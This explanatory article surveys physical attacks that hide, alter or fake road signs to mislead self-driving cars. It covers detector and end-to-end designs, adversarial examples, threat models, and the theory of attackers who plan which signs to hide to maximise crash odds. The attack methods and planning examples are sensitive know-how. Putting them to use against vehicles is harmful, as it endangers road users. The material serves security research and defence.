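# Attacks That Hide or Alter Road Signs to Mislead Self-Driving Vehicles

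## How a self-driving car reads signs and turns them into driving

A sign attack on a self-driving vehicle involves hiding, altering or planting road signs to change how the vehicle drives, without tampering with its software. Road signs stand in public places where anyone can reach them, and a vehicle that drives by its sensors acts on its reading of a sign even when that reading is wrong. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists demonstrations on physical signs going back to 2017.

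These attacks target traffic sign recognition, which uses a camera and software to find and read road signs. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of it in at least 13 of the 15 car brands that sold best in the United States in 2023. Cars respond to the signs they read in very different ways, from lighting an icon on the dashboard to braking for a junction.

### One stop sign, two designs

In the traditional design, which engineers call modular, a car approaching a stop sign at a junction uses a series of programs, each of which does one part of the job and passes its results to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives the order as sensing, locating the car on a map, perception, prediction of what other road users will do, planning, and control.

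Reading a sign starts with the car's camera, which captures many images a second. Each image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of every pixel. A sign's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a sign appears half as tall at 40 metres as at 20, and a distant sign may cover too few pixels to be read.

The detector comes next. It is a neural network, a long chain of weighted sums whose weights come from training on labelled pictures. For each candidate region of the image, a typical detector outputs an estimate of whether the region contains an object, the position of a box around the object, and a probability for each category on its list, such as stop sign, speed limit or pedestrian. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes this output for YOLO v5, one of a family of fast detectors that appear throughout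 research on sign attacks.

A detection in a single image is weak evidence, so a tracker links detections from one image to the next. It typically accepts an object only after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, accepts an object after four detections and drops it after six misses. For a tracked stop sign, the planner sets a stopping point at the line and calculates how the car should slow as it approaches. The controller turns that plan into brake pressure.

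The planner receives only a short summary from the earlier stages, not the camera image. If the detector doesn't report a stop sign, the planner has no sign to stop for unless a stored map supplies it. Missing the sign in a few images may do no harm, though, because the tracker retains signs that were detected earlier.

The newer design is end-to-end. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any system trained as a whole to turn driving inputs into a driving action or planned path. The inputs may be camera images, the car's own motion and the route. The output is now usually a path, which a controller then follows. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single neural network replaced the earlier stack, from camera input to steering and brakes.

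An end-to-end driving network first learns to copy human drivers. In recordings of human driving, images with a red octagon near a junction mostly go together with a car slowing to a halt, and training adjusts the weights until similar images yield a similar path. A second phase, reinforcement learning, rewards safe and smooth driving, especially in rare situations. At a stop sign, the trained network plans a path that slows and ends at the line, but nothing inside it has to correspond to the message "stop sign ahead". The painted line or the shape of the junction may contribute to the path along with the octagon, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each one counts. Defeating a sign detector therefore does not necessarily change the path of an end-to-end system.

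The two designs overlap. Guan and colleagues stress that many end-to-end systems still detect objects and build maps internally, but with every part trained to improve the final plan. NVIDIA's design for Mercedes runs an end-to-end network beside a more classical, rule-based system and falls back on the rule-based system when confidence drops.

### State, observation, policy, closed loop

Both designs can be described in terms of states, observations, policies and actions. The state is the actual situation, including the car's position, its speed and whether the law requires it to stop at the next junction. The observation is the sensor data about that state. A policy is the rule, here usually a trained neural network, that turns observations into actions. If the observation at step t is o(t) and the policy is π, the action is a(t) = π(o(t)), although real systems usually also use observations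 from the last few seconds.

A misleading sticker on a stop sign changes the observation but not the part of the state that matters, since drivers must still stop. The policy chooses actions based only on the observation.

The fourth term describes how the steps connect. Driving is a closed loop because each action changes the state and therefore what the car observes next. A car that brakes a second late is closer to the line and going faster than it should be when the next image arrives. Researchers can also test a policy in open loop, by showing it recorded drives and comparing its planned path with what the human driver did. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but Guan and colleagues point out that they cannot measure whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes. Policies that learn by copying human drivers are weak at recovery. Once such a policy strays from the way the humans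 drove, it meets situations that are rare in its training data, and one error can lead to the next. An attacker may be able to exploit this weakness by acting several times during a drive, but not by fooling a single image.

### Why a small change to an image can have a large effect

An adversarial example is an input an attacker designs to make a model make a mistake. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) is still the easiest explanation of them to follow.

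Take the simplest possible stop-sign classifier. It multiplies each number x in the image by a weight w and adds up the results, and a high total means "stop sign". Now let an attacker change every number by at most a tiny amount ε. The attacker lowers the numbers that have positive weights and raises those that have negative weights. Each change moves the total very little, but every one of them moves it in the same direction. With n numbers and an average weight of size m, the total falls by

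ε × m × n.

The limit ε can be too small for anyone to notice even when n is very large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the average weight is 0.01 and the attacker shifts each number by one step out of 255, the total moves by about 5.9. Classifiers commonly use a logistic scale to turn totals into probabilities, and on that scale a shift of 5.9 is enough to lower the probability of "stop sign" from 95% to 5%.

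The changes add up because each is chosen to push the total in the same direction. Random noise of the same strength raises the total about as often as it lowers it, so the effects largely cancel. This is one reason a grainy image seldom misleads a classifier the way a designed pattern does. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a designed pattern on a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The pattern raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits.

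Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same trick to work. Someone tampering with a physical sign cannot change every pixel slightly, so they change a limited area a lot. The sum then has fewer terms, but each is larger. The pattern also has to keep working as the car approaches and the distance, angle and light change. Many attacks that succeed on a computer fail on a road for this reason.

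The weighted sum may not be the underlying cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed the problem to patterns in the training data that predict the right answer but are brittle and mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes it to networks representing more features than they have neurons, so that the features interfere with one another. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the space of possible images a network confidently assigns to one category. For small images made of 3,072 numbers, this region had about 3,060 effective dimensions, against roughly 20 or fewer for natural photographs of the same thing. If the region for "cat" fills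 nearly all of the space, every picture of a dog lies close to something the network labels a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to fool, which fits this explanation, but even the most robust ones remained far from the figure for natural photographs. These accounts may overlap, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still treats the origin of adversarial examples as an open question, so there is not yet an agreed cause from which to derive a fix.

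### Hiding, altering, appearing

A hiding attack stops a car's detector from detecting a real sign. For example, stickers on a stop sign can make the detector miss it, even though human drivers still recognise it. If nothing else prompts the car to stop, it drives through the junction.

An altering attack makes a self-driving car mistake one sign for another. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which sunlight reflected onto a 30 km/h sign caused a classifier to classify it as 80. Jia and colleagues distinguish attacks that aim for a particular misreading from those that aim for any misreading. The first kind is more dangerous because the attacker chooses the error.

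An appearing attack makes the vehicle detect a sign that is not there. A harmless everyday version is a picture of a stop sign in an advertisement on the back of a bus. The robotaxi company Waymo (2021) mentions this case when explaining why its cars check camera images against lidar, which measures distances with laser light. An appearing attack would likely make a car brake for no reason, perhaps with other traffic close behind.

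A real stop sign that a prankster puts up in the wrong place can mislead a car, but it misleads people too, and the detector has read it correctly. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore counts an object as an appearing attack only if human observers do not mistake it for the sign. In its user study, 21% of participants mistook the objects generated by its method for a normal sign. 68% did so for a competing design that contained the word STOP, so much of that design's success with detectors may come from looking like a stop sign.

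What people see also separates a designed pattern from plain obstruction. A bag over a stop sign, or a branch in front of it, removes the information from the image. Obstruction requires no knowledge of any model and works on human drivers too. No improvement to the neural network can recover a sign that is blocked from the camera's view, so the car has to rely on another source, such as a map or the layout of the junction. A designed pattern leaves the sign legible to people. Because the information is still in the image, a better model might read it correctly, and a different model may not fail at all. Both methods count as hiding a sign, but evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

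### How long the car has

A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres every second. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. In their 2023 study of stop-sign attacks, Wang and colleagues used decelerations of 6.0 m/s² for the hardest braking and 3.4 m/s² for safe, gentler braking, which give braking distances of 15 metres and about 26 metres.

The car must detect the sign before it reaches that distance. How much earlier it can depends heavily on the detector. In outdoor recordings of an unaltered stop sign, the older YOLO v3 detected the sign in 80% of images at 20 to 25 metres but in only 12% at 25 to 30. YOLO v5 detected it in 52% at 30 to 35 metres. Faster R-CNN, which is slower and more accurate, detected it every time out to 45 metres, where the test ended. Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* reports that the company's purpose-built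 cameras can detect stop signs more than 500 metres away.

The time available is the detection distance minus the braking distance, divided by the speed:

| Sign first detectable at | Time left if the car brakes hard (15 m) | Time left if it brakes gently (26 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 0.7 s | too late already |
| 35 m | 1.5 s | 0.6 s |
| 45 m | 2.2 s | 1.4 s |
| 500 m | 36 s | 35 s |

A detector that recognises the sign at 25 metres leaves the car 0.7 seconds, or about 15 images at 20 images a second. A tracker that requires four detections in a row uses at least 0.2 seconds of that, during which the car travels almost three metres. At 35 mph the hard-braking distance grows to about 20 metres, so the same detector leaves the car only 0.3 seconds.

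A hiding attack has to make the detector miss the sign at the right distances. A pattern that works only within the last 15 metres is too late to prevent the stop, because the car should already be braking. A pattern that works only at long range leaves the car time to detect the sign as it gets nearer. The attack has to work between these distances almost without a break, since a short run of detections is enough for the tracker to register the sign. This is harder still if the tracker is slow to drop a sign. One research setting that Wang and colleagues tried waits for 40 misses in a row, which takes two seconds at 20 images a second, or 27 metres of road at 30 mph. Some commercial cars keep a sign in force until they have passed it.

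### Which vehicles act on signs in 2026

Many cars only inform the driver. In the European Union, all new cars sold since July 2024 must have intelligent speed assistance, which compares the car's speed with the limit. According to Fox News, it may beep, vibrate or slow the vehicle. The limit can come from the camera, stored maps or both. In 2023, the supplier Mobileye announced a version that uses only the camera, according to Electronic Design's *Mobileye Launches First Camera-Only ISA System to Meet New EU Standards* (2023). In a car that only informs the driver, a misread sign mostly produces a wrong icon or warning, and the harm depends on whether the driver believes it.

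Tesla's cars can act on signs directly. The owner's manual page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a feature that stops the car at stop signs and then waits for the driver to press the accelerator. The feature relies mainly on cameras. Maps improve its accuracy, but the manual warns that they do not include every stop sign, and that the car may ignore an intersection hidden behind a tree or a large vehicle, or sometimes slow down for a sign it has detected wrongly. Tesla's more capable system drives a whole route under the driver's supervision. It is called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States, but Tesla has renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Nebot and Berrio Perez expected Rivian and Mercedes to release similar supervised systems during 2026, with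 Mercedes using NVIDIA's technology. In all of these systems, the driver is supposed to watch the road and can brake for a sign the car has missed, if they notice in time that the car is not slowing.

Waymo maps an area in detail, including its stop signs, before its driverless taxis begin work there. The cars then compare this map with what their sensors detect, and the map still shows a stop sign even if it disappears from the camera image.

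## What the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do

The danger from a missing or altered sign depends on the attacker as well as on the car. Security researchers use a threat model to set out what they assume the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, results are hard to compare, because two papers may both report fooling a self-driving car when one attacker put a sticker on a sign and the other rewrote the camera's images inside the car's computer. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviews 21 papers on attacks that make a whole vehicle misbehave, 18 on cars and three on drones. Many of the papers did not state their threat model, so the reviewers had to infer it from the description of the algorithm.

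Threat models for sign attacks differ mainly in the attacker's goal, knowledge of the target model, point of access, attack budget, need for stealth, and ability to observe the vehicle's response.

### Goal and knowledge

The attacker may want to cause a crash, a traffic violation, a needless stop or a diversion to a place the attacker chooses. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) links three such goals to specific misreadings. The attacker tries to make the classifier read any speed-limit sign as the lowest limit to make the car brake, or as the highest to make it speed. To make the car run a stop sign, the attacker tries to have the sign read as a speed limit. This was the hardest of the three, probably because the two kinds of sign look so different.

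Diverting a vehicle takes longer. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) describes an "enchanting" attack in which Lin and colleagues lured game-playing programs from their current state to a chosen one within a set number of steps. Most research on attacking learned driving policies aims to cause crashes. For example, *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) and *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) both describe training an attacking program to cause collisions. By that measure, an attack that makes a car run a stop sign without a collision has failed, although another attacker may want only the violation.

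An attacker may be assumed to know everything about the model, nothing about it, or something in between. A white-box attacker has the network's structure and weights and can calculate which way to change each pixel, as with the weighted sum in the simple stop-sign classifier. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model but may be able to give it images and observe its outputs. An attacker who cannot do even that can design the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target, which is known as transfer. The other model may be a public detector or a replica trained on the target's observed behaviour. Transfer is possible because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. In early experiments on game-playing policies, Behzadan and Munir found that more than 70% of their altered images transferred from one policy to another.

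Wang and colleagues regard transfer as the most realistic assumption for commercial cars, since manufacturers keep their software closed and there is no general way to reverse-engineer it. Most research assumes the attacker knows more about the model, and only four of the 21 papers in the taxonomy used a black-box attack on it. Almost none of the papers required inside knowledge of the rest of the vehicle.

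An attacker described as "black-box" can also have more access than the term suggests. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for an attacker who cannot look inside the car's sign-reading network but has a working copy of it, which a stranger at the roadside does not have.

### Access: the roadside and the data stream

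An attacker can interfere with the sign itself, using stickers or posters; with the light falling on it, using projectors or lamps; with the sensor; or with the data passing from the sensor to the policy. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected a pattern onto a stop sign so that detectors missed it. Nassi and colleagues projected images of people and signs onto roads and flat surfaces. In *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2022) divide sensor attacks into jamming, such as blinding a camera with bright light, and spoofing, which feeds the sensor a false signal.

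To interfere with the data stream, an attacker needs a way into the vehicle, such as malware. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list papers in which attackers changed the surroundings (ten papers), interfered with sensors (two), altered the model's input directly (six), or tampered with training data (three). One paper appears in two of these groups. The reviewers judge changes to the surroundings the easiest to carry out.

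Attacks on driving policies are often of the inside kind. In the attack by Fan and colleagues, the policy receives

o′(t) = o(t) + x(t) × δ(t)

in place of the true observation o(t). Here x(t) is 1 at the steps the attacker chooses and 0 at all others. The attacker calculates the change δ(t) from the policy itself and may shift no number in the observation by more than a small limit ε. Xiong and Chang instead replace the current camera image, or the numbers describing the car's motion and planned route, with the version from a few steps earlier. The picture and the numbers then describe different moments.

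An attacker who alters a road sign controls only the part of the camera image that the sign covers, and cannot compute a fresh change for each image as the car approaches. A stop sign 75 centimetres wide, seen from 25 metres by a widescreen camera with a 60-degree field of view, covers about a thousandth of the image. An attack can assume little knowledge of the model and still assume more control than this. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker knows only recordings of the task done safely, yet alters what the controller receives at every step.

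*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes digital attacks as more flexible than physical ones, easier to implement and better suited to testing a policy systematically. They are still useful as stress tests, but their success rates don't estimate what a person with a sticker could achieve. Nor are those rates a safe upper limit, because a bag over a sign changes the pixels it covers by far more than the ε allowed in a digital attack.

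Some researchers assume a more realistic attacker, who can only add a patch that someone could print and place in the scene. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested such patches on recorded drives with DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner. The share of plans that came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. An attacker without access to individual pixels is therefore still a threat, though a freely designed patch differs from a missing sign.

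### Budget, stealth and feedback

The attack budget limits how often or how strongly the attacker may interfere. Fan and colleagues cap the number of attacked steps far below the number of steps in the drive. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) justifies such a cap by arguing that real-world disturbances are infrequent, so an attacker has to save them for critical moments. Fan and colleagues point out that the critical moment at a junction is often the crossing.

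A budget counted in steps is a poor measure of a roadside attacker's limits. The car in the earlier example has about 15 images in which to detect a stop sign. An attacker in the data stream needs 15 steps to hide the sign in all of them. An attacker with a sticker needs only one visit to the sign, and the sticker keeps working on every later car that it can fool. The roadside attacker is limited instead by the number of visits, the number of places, and the time before somebody intervenes.

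In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues set out a scale of stealth that runs from changes nobody could detect, to changes that preserve the content, to inputs that merely look unsuspicious, to any input the attacker likes. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need undetectable changes and found no compelling case. Even moderate stealth is difficult for road signs because, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), signs look so uniform that added patterns are very noticeable. *Rogue Signs* (2018) avoids this problem by disguising false signs as advertisements and logos, which people expect to vary.

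Finally, attackers differ in how much feedback they get from the vehicle. Someone who puts up a sticker and leaves gets none. An iterative adversary watches and adapts, but what it can observe depends on its access. A bystander sees only whether the car slows down, while Xiong and Chang's attacking program receives, before the car has moved, the action that the policy would take on unaltered data.

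The table places six attacks on these axes. The top row covers the stickers used by Evtimov and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that these stickers made a classifier classify a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in a stationary laboratory test.

| Attack | Goal | Knowledge of the model | Access | Budget | Stealth | Sees the response? |
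|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers (Evtimov and colleagues) | Stop sign misread | White-box | Sign | One sign, altered once | Visible, sign still legible | No |
| Phantoms (Nassi and colleagues) | Reaction to a false sign or person | Black-box | Projected light | Split-second projections | Soon gone | Not needed |
| Projected pattern (Lovisotto and colleagues) | Stop sign missed | White-box or transfer | Light on the sign | On or off at will | Leaves no trace | Not needed |
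| Flickering light (Guo and colleagues) | Sign misread | White-box, or a working copy | Light on the sign; one version also needs the car | Throughout the approach | Flicker invisible to people | Tracks position only |
| Altered observations (Fan and colleagues) | Collision | White-box | Data stream | Few steps per drive | Small change to each number | Yes, every step |
| Delayed data (Xiong and Chang) | Collision | Intended actions, not internals | Data stream | Fixed number of steps | Each delayed image is genuine | Yes, every step |

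Only two of the six attackers see the vehicle's response at every step, and both already have access to its data stream. None combines roadside access with a view of how the vehicle responds. Behzadan and Munir mention a closer match to that combination from their earlier work, in which an attacker manipulated the path of a vehicle with a learned driving policy by rearranging obstacles on the road one after another.

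### Why not just knock the sign over?

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that the stop-sign scenario justified much of the research built on it. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. A subtle pattern takes effort and expertise to make and may not work on the system in the car. Knocking over the sign requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. They argued that research on classifier errors may be missing what matters for security if an attacker can achieve the same goal more easily without causing such an error.

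They added that cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs down, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and no detector finds every sign. Designers must therefore build cars that stay safe when the detector finds no sign. A detector that resists tiny malicious changes but does worse on ordinary signs would not obviously be an improvement.

The argument about cost is hard to dispute. The claim that the simple attack always works is true of the detector, but may not be true of a car that also has a map.

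The point about missing signs is weaker than it looks because it treats accidental loss and deliberate removal alike. Suppose, for illustration, that one stop sign in 1,000 is missing and that a car running a stop sign meets cross traffic one time in 100. The two would then coincide by chance at one junction in 100,000. An attacker can make them coincide on purpose by choosing the junction and the hour. A car could therefore have an excellent record with signs that go missing by accident and still be vulnerable to someone who chooses which sign to remove.

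### What a designed pattern adds

Defenders of the research can answer that a designed pattern, unlike a fallen sign, may leave human drivers unaffected, go unnoticed by repair crews, affect only one make of car, or work only when the attacker switches it on.

If an attack spares human drivers, only the self-driving car fails to stop, and the failure looks like the car's own fault, which suits an attacker who wants to discredit a company or the technology. Sparing human drivers has little value for someone who simply wants a crash, and in a supervised car it is a drawback, since the driver can read the sign and brake. To spare them, the attacker only has to keep the sign readable to people, who may well notice the tampering. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that a single plain black or white sticker could make a research classifier misread signs in Street View pictures, with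 up to 90% confidence in the wrong answer.

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may last longer before anyone discovers it and repairs the sign. This matters for goals that need many cars or many attempts, such as causing repeated violations or slowly targeting one fleet. It hardly matters for causing a single crash, because the attack only has to work while one car passes. An overgrown branch can also hide a sign and look innocent, so an attacker doesn't need a designed pattern to avoid suspicion. A pattern that stays up for a long time also gives the manufacturer time to collect images of it and retrain the detector.

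An attacker should in principle be able to target one make of car, because different networks fail on different patterns. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tried 30 combinations of published attack, stand-in model, sign and commercial car. Two worked, both on the stop-sign function of the same car model. This selectivity was accidental, because the researchers had designed the patterns on public detectors, not for a particular car. To choose the make, an attacker needs its software, or a car of that make on which to test many patterns. A rival or a well-funded saboteur who wants to damage one manufacturer could conceivably get one of these. Targeting a robotaxi is harder, because the attacker cannot buy one and test it in private.

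Lovisotto and colleagues accept much of the objection but see an advantage in an attack that can be switched on at will. They write that a sticker that always hides a stop sign is "equivalent to removing the sign from the road or covering it". An attacker who uses projected light instead needs a line of sight to the sign but need not touch it, and can wait for a particular vehicle. The light also leaves nothing behind, which would hinder an investigation. This reply fits an attack on one chosen car better than the others do.

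Shining light on a sign requires more of the attacker. In Guo and colleagues' example, direct sun puts roughly nine times as much light on the sign as an ordinary projector does, so the method suits dim conditions. They assume the attacker has a lamp near the sign, equipment that tracks the approaching car, several facts about the car's camera, and access to its sign-reading network. To make the car misread the sign in a chosen way, the attacker also needs a device attached to the car, which they suggest a colluding garage could fit. The night-time patches that Gupta and Passerone describe require less because headlights activate them, but every passing car does this, so the attacker can't choose which cars to target.

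Plain obstruction can also be temporary. A van parked in front of a sign hides it only until the van drives off. The van also hides the sign from human drivers, and the attacker cannot time the attack as precisely as with light, but these drawbacks may not matter to an attacker who wants only a single crash or violation. A designed pattern is worth the extra effort mainly when the attacker wants the car to be blamed, wants to target one make of car, or must not leave evidence.

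### What plain obstruction demands

The objection therefore counts against subtle patterns as the main threat, but not against sign attacks in general. An attacker could still hide or remove signs by ordinary means, choosing carefully which ones and when. Behzadan and Munir distinguish information about the agent, such as its network and training, from information about its environment. Most published attacks on sign detectors depend on the first kind, whereas strategic obstruction depends almost entirely on the second.

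Such an attacker has to know where a missing sign would matter, because at many junctions the road layout or the traffic would make a car slow down anyway. To attack a particular vehicle, the attacker has to know its route, and to divert it, where the alternative routes lead. The attacker also has to time the attack, because cross traffic is a danger only if it is present when the car enters the junction, and hiding a sign may achieve nothing if the car has already detected it and remembers signs.

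The attacker still benefits from knowing something about the vehicle, especially whether it has a map that records the sign. The attacker can learn part of this without seeing the software, by watching how such cars behave where a sign is already missing. Keeping the network secret therefore gives little protection here, although it does hinder a white-box attack.

The assumptions about stealth, feedback and budget also differ from those in most research on driving policies. Stealth means not being caught in the act, or making the obstruction look accidental. Feedback is sparse, perhaps one observation per junction of whether the car stopped, although that may be enough to help the attacker choose the next sign. The attacker's budget depends on how many signs they can reach, how long each stays hidden, and how many times the vehicle comes past, so a limit on pixel changes is not a useful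 measure of it.

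## Theory: an adversary who acts again and again on what the driver sees

An attacker who can hide several signs during one drive must choose which ones, and the best choice at one junction may depend on what the car will meet three junctions later. Human drivers solve the same kind of problem when they change lanes early for an exit. A standard mathematical model of such problems needs only one addition to cover attacks on what a car observes.

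### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes an agent that acts step by step when outcomes depend partly on chance. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of reaching each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. The state of a car near a junction therefore has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as the other traffic. The reward might be slightly positive for each step of progress and very negative for a crash.

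The value V(s) of a policy is the total reward it can expect from state s onwards, with later steps counting slightly less:

V(s) = the average of r(0) + γ × r(1) + γ² × r(2) + …

The discount factor γ is a number just under 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 100.

The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. If the task has a last step, one can therefore compute the values by backward induction, starting at the end, where they are obvious, and working back to the beginning. Reinforcement learning estimates the same values by trial and error when nobody knows the probabilities. In an ordinary MDP, some policy that uses neither memory nor randomness is best from every state.

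### Changing the observation and leaving the state alone

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) added an adversary to this model and called the result a state-adversarial MDP. At each step the adversary sees the true state s and picks an observation o from a permitted set B(s). The policy chooses an action based on o, but the next state depends on that action and s. Suppose the true state is "stop sign ahead, lorry coming from the left", and B(s) includes "no sign, lorry coming from the left, still far away". The adversary can show the car that harmless scene, but doing so does not delay the lorry.

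Fog and other ordinary sensor trouble can hide a sign, but the probability doesn't depend on how a particular car would react. The usual model of imperfect sensing, the partially observable MDP, gives each observation a fixed probability in each state. An adversary instead picks whichever observation makes the car's policy do worst, so the probabilities change when the policy does.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes attacks on the state from attacks on the observation. Parking a van across a lane changes the state of the world, whereas putting a bag over a stop sign changes only what the driver observes.

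### The attacker's planning problem

Now hold the driving policy fixed, as it is in a real car between software updates. To the attacker, the car is then just one more part of the environment, a mechanism that responds to each observation in a set way. The attacker's "actions" are the observations to show, and the attacker's reward is the car's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is an ordinary MDP. For a policy that picks one definite action per observation, the car's value under the strongest attack satisfies

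V(s) = the minimum, over every o in B(s), of [R(s, π(o)) + γ × the average of V(s′)].

For each permitted observation, the attacker works out what the car would do, then picks the observation that gives the car the lowest sum of immediate and later reward. Because the problem is an ordinary MDP, a best attack always exists, and it needs no randomness. If the car's policy has no memory, the attack doesn't need memory either.

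It also means that reinforcement learning can find the attack. In a follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an attacking program that could run the victim's policy but had no access to its internals. One victim was a simulated four-legged robot that earned about 5,690 points per run by moving forward. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to about 270 by nearly stopping the robot. The trained attacker lowered it to about −870 by making the robot walk the wrong way.

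The same paper has a small example that is more relevant to road signs. An agent crosses a grid towards a target while avoiding traps. It uses an exact table of the best moves instead of a neural network. An adversary that can shift the agent's apparent position by one square can send it into a trap again and again. The 2021 paper therefore separates two weaknesses. A network can misread its input, which designed patterns exploit, and a policy can be fragile even when it reads its input perfectly, which a bag over a sign exploits.

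McMahan and colleagues extended the result to attackers with any goal, such as making the car follow a chosen route. They also allowed for policies with a limited memory, such as a car's tracker that keeps a sign in force for several missed images, by adding the remembered history to the attacker's states. In all these cases, the time needed to compute the best attack grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Computing the best defence, even approximately, is NP-hard once the attacker can alter observations, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Some defences are still easy to find. In McMahan and colleagues' 10-by-10 grid, an agent that assumed attacks only in the two unmonitored corners found a route between them and lost nothing, because the safe route was just as short.

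*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) uses the same reduction in a driving simulator. The attacker is another car, which learns manoeuvres that cause cars with fixed policies to make errors.

### Two signs and a closed road

A made-up example shows what planning adds. Suppose an attacker may hide two signs. The car first comes to a detour sign, which directs it off a road that is closed further on. Hiding that sign causes no immediate harm, but it keeps the car on the closed road, where there is one last warning before the danger. Hiding that warning too gives a 0.6 chance of a crash. If the car takes the detour instead, it passes two stop signs, and hiding either one gives a 0.02 chance of a crash, because there is seldom any cross traffic.

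Backward induction starts with the last signs on each route. The value here is the highest crash probability the attacker can still achieve, with no discounting.

| Next sign | Signs the attacker may still hide | Best act | Chance of a crash from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last warning, closed road | 1 | Hide it | 0.6 |
| Second stop sign, detour | 1 | Hide it | 0.02 |
| First stop sign, detour | 2 | Hide it, then the second | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396 |
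| Detour sign | 2 | Hide it | 0.6 |

At the detour sign, the attacker who plans ahead compares 0.6 with 0.0396 and hides the sign. An attacker who looks only at immediate harm sees no gain in hiding it, saves both acts for the stop signs and ends up with about 0.04. Planning makes the attack 15 times as dangerous, although both attackers hide the same number of signs. If the planner could hide only one sign, it would also leave the detour sign alone, because the car would still see the last warning.

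The example assumes that a car that doesn't see the detour sign always drives on. Suppose instead that it drives on with probability d and otherwise turns off, perhaps because its map shows the closure. An iterative adversary can watch which way the car goes and choose its second act accordingly, which gives a crash probability of 0.6 × d + 0.02 × (1 − d). This is higher than 0.0396 whenever d is above about 3.4%. For an attacker who has to choose both signs in advance, the crash probability is 0.6 × d, which is higher than 0.0396 only when d is above about 6.6%. At d = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.31 with watching and 0.30 without. Nearly all of the danger in this example comes from the attacker's knowledge of the roads, so an attacker with no feedback could still be a serious threat. Watching the car would add more if the detour also led somewhere dangerous.

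The luring attacks on game-playing programs rest on the same logic of accepting no gain now in order to reach a worse state later.

### No policy is best from every state

The car's side of the problem is mathematically harder than the attacker's. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that, under the strongest attack, there may be no policy that is best from every state, and that a policy with some randomness in its actions can outperform every deterministic one in some states.

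Their proof uses a toy world with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". The agent gets a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1, and 1 for staying in state 2 or state 3. The adversary can make any state look like any other. With γ = 0.99, the values under the strongest attack are as follows.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy if nobody attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
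| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

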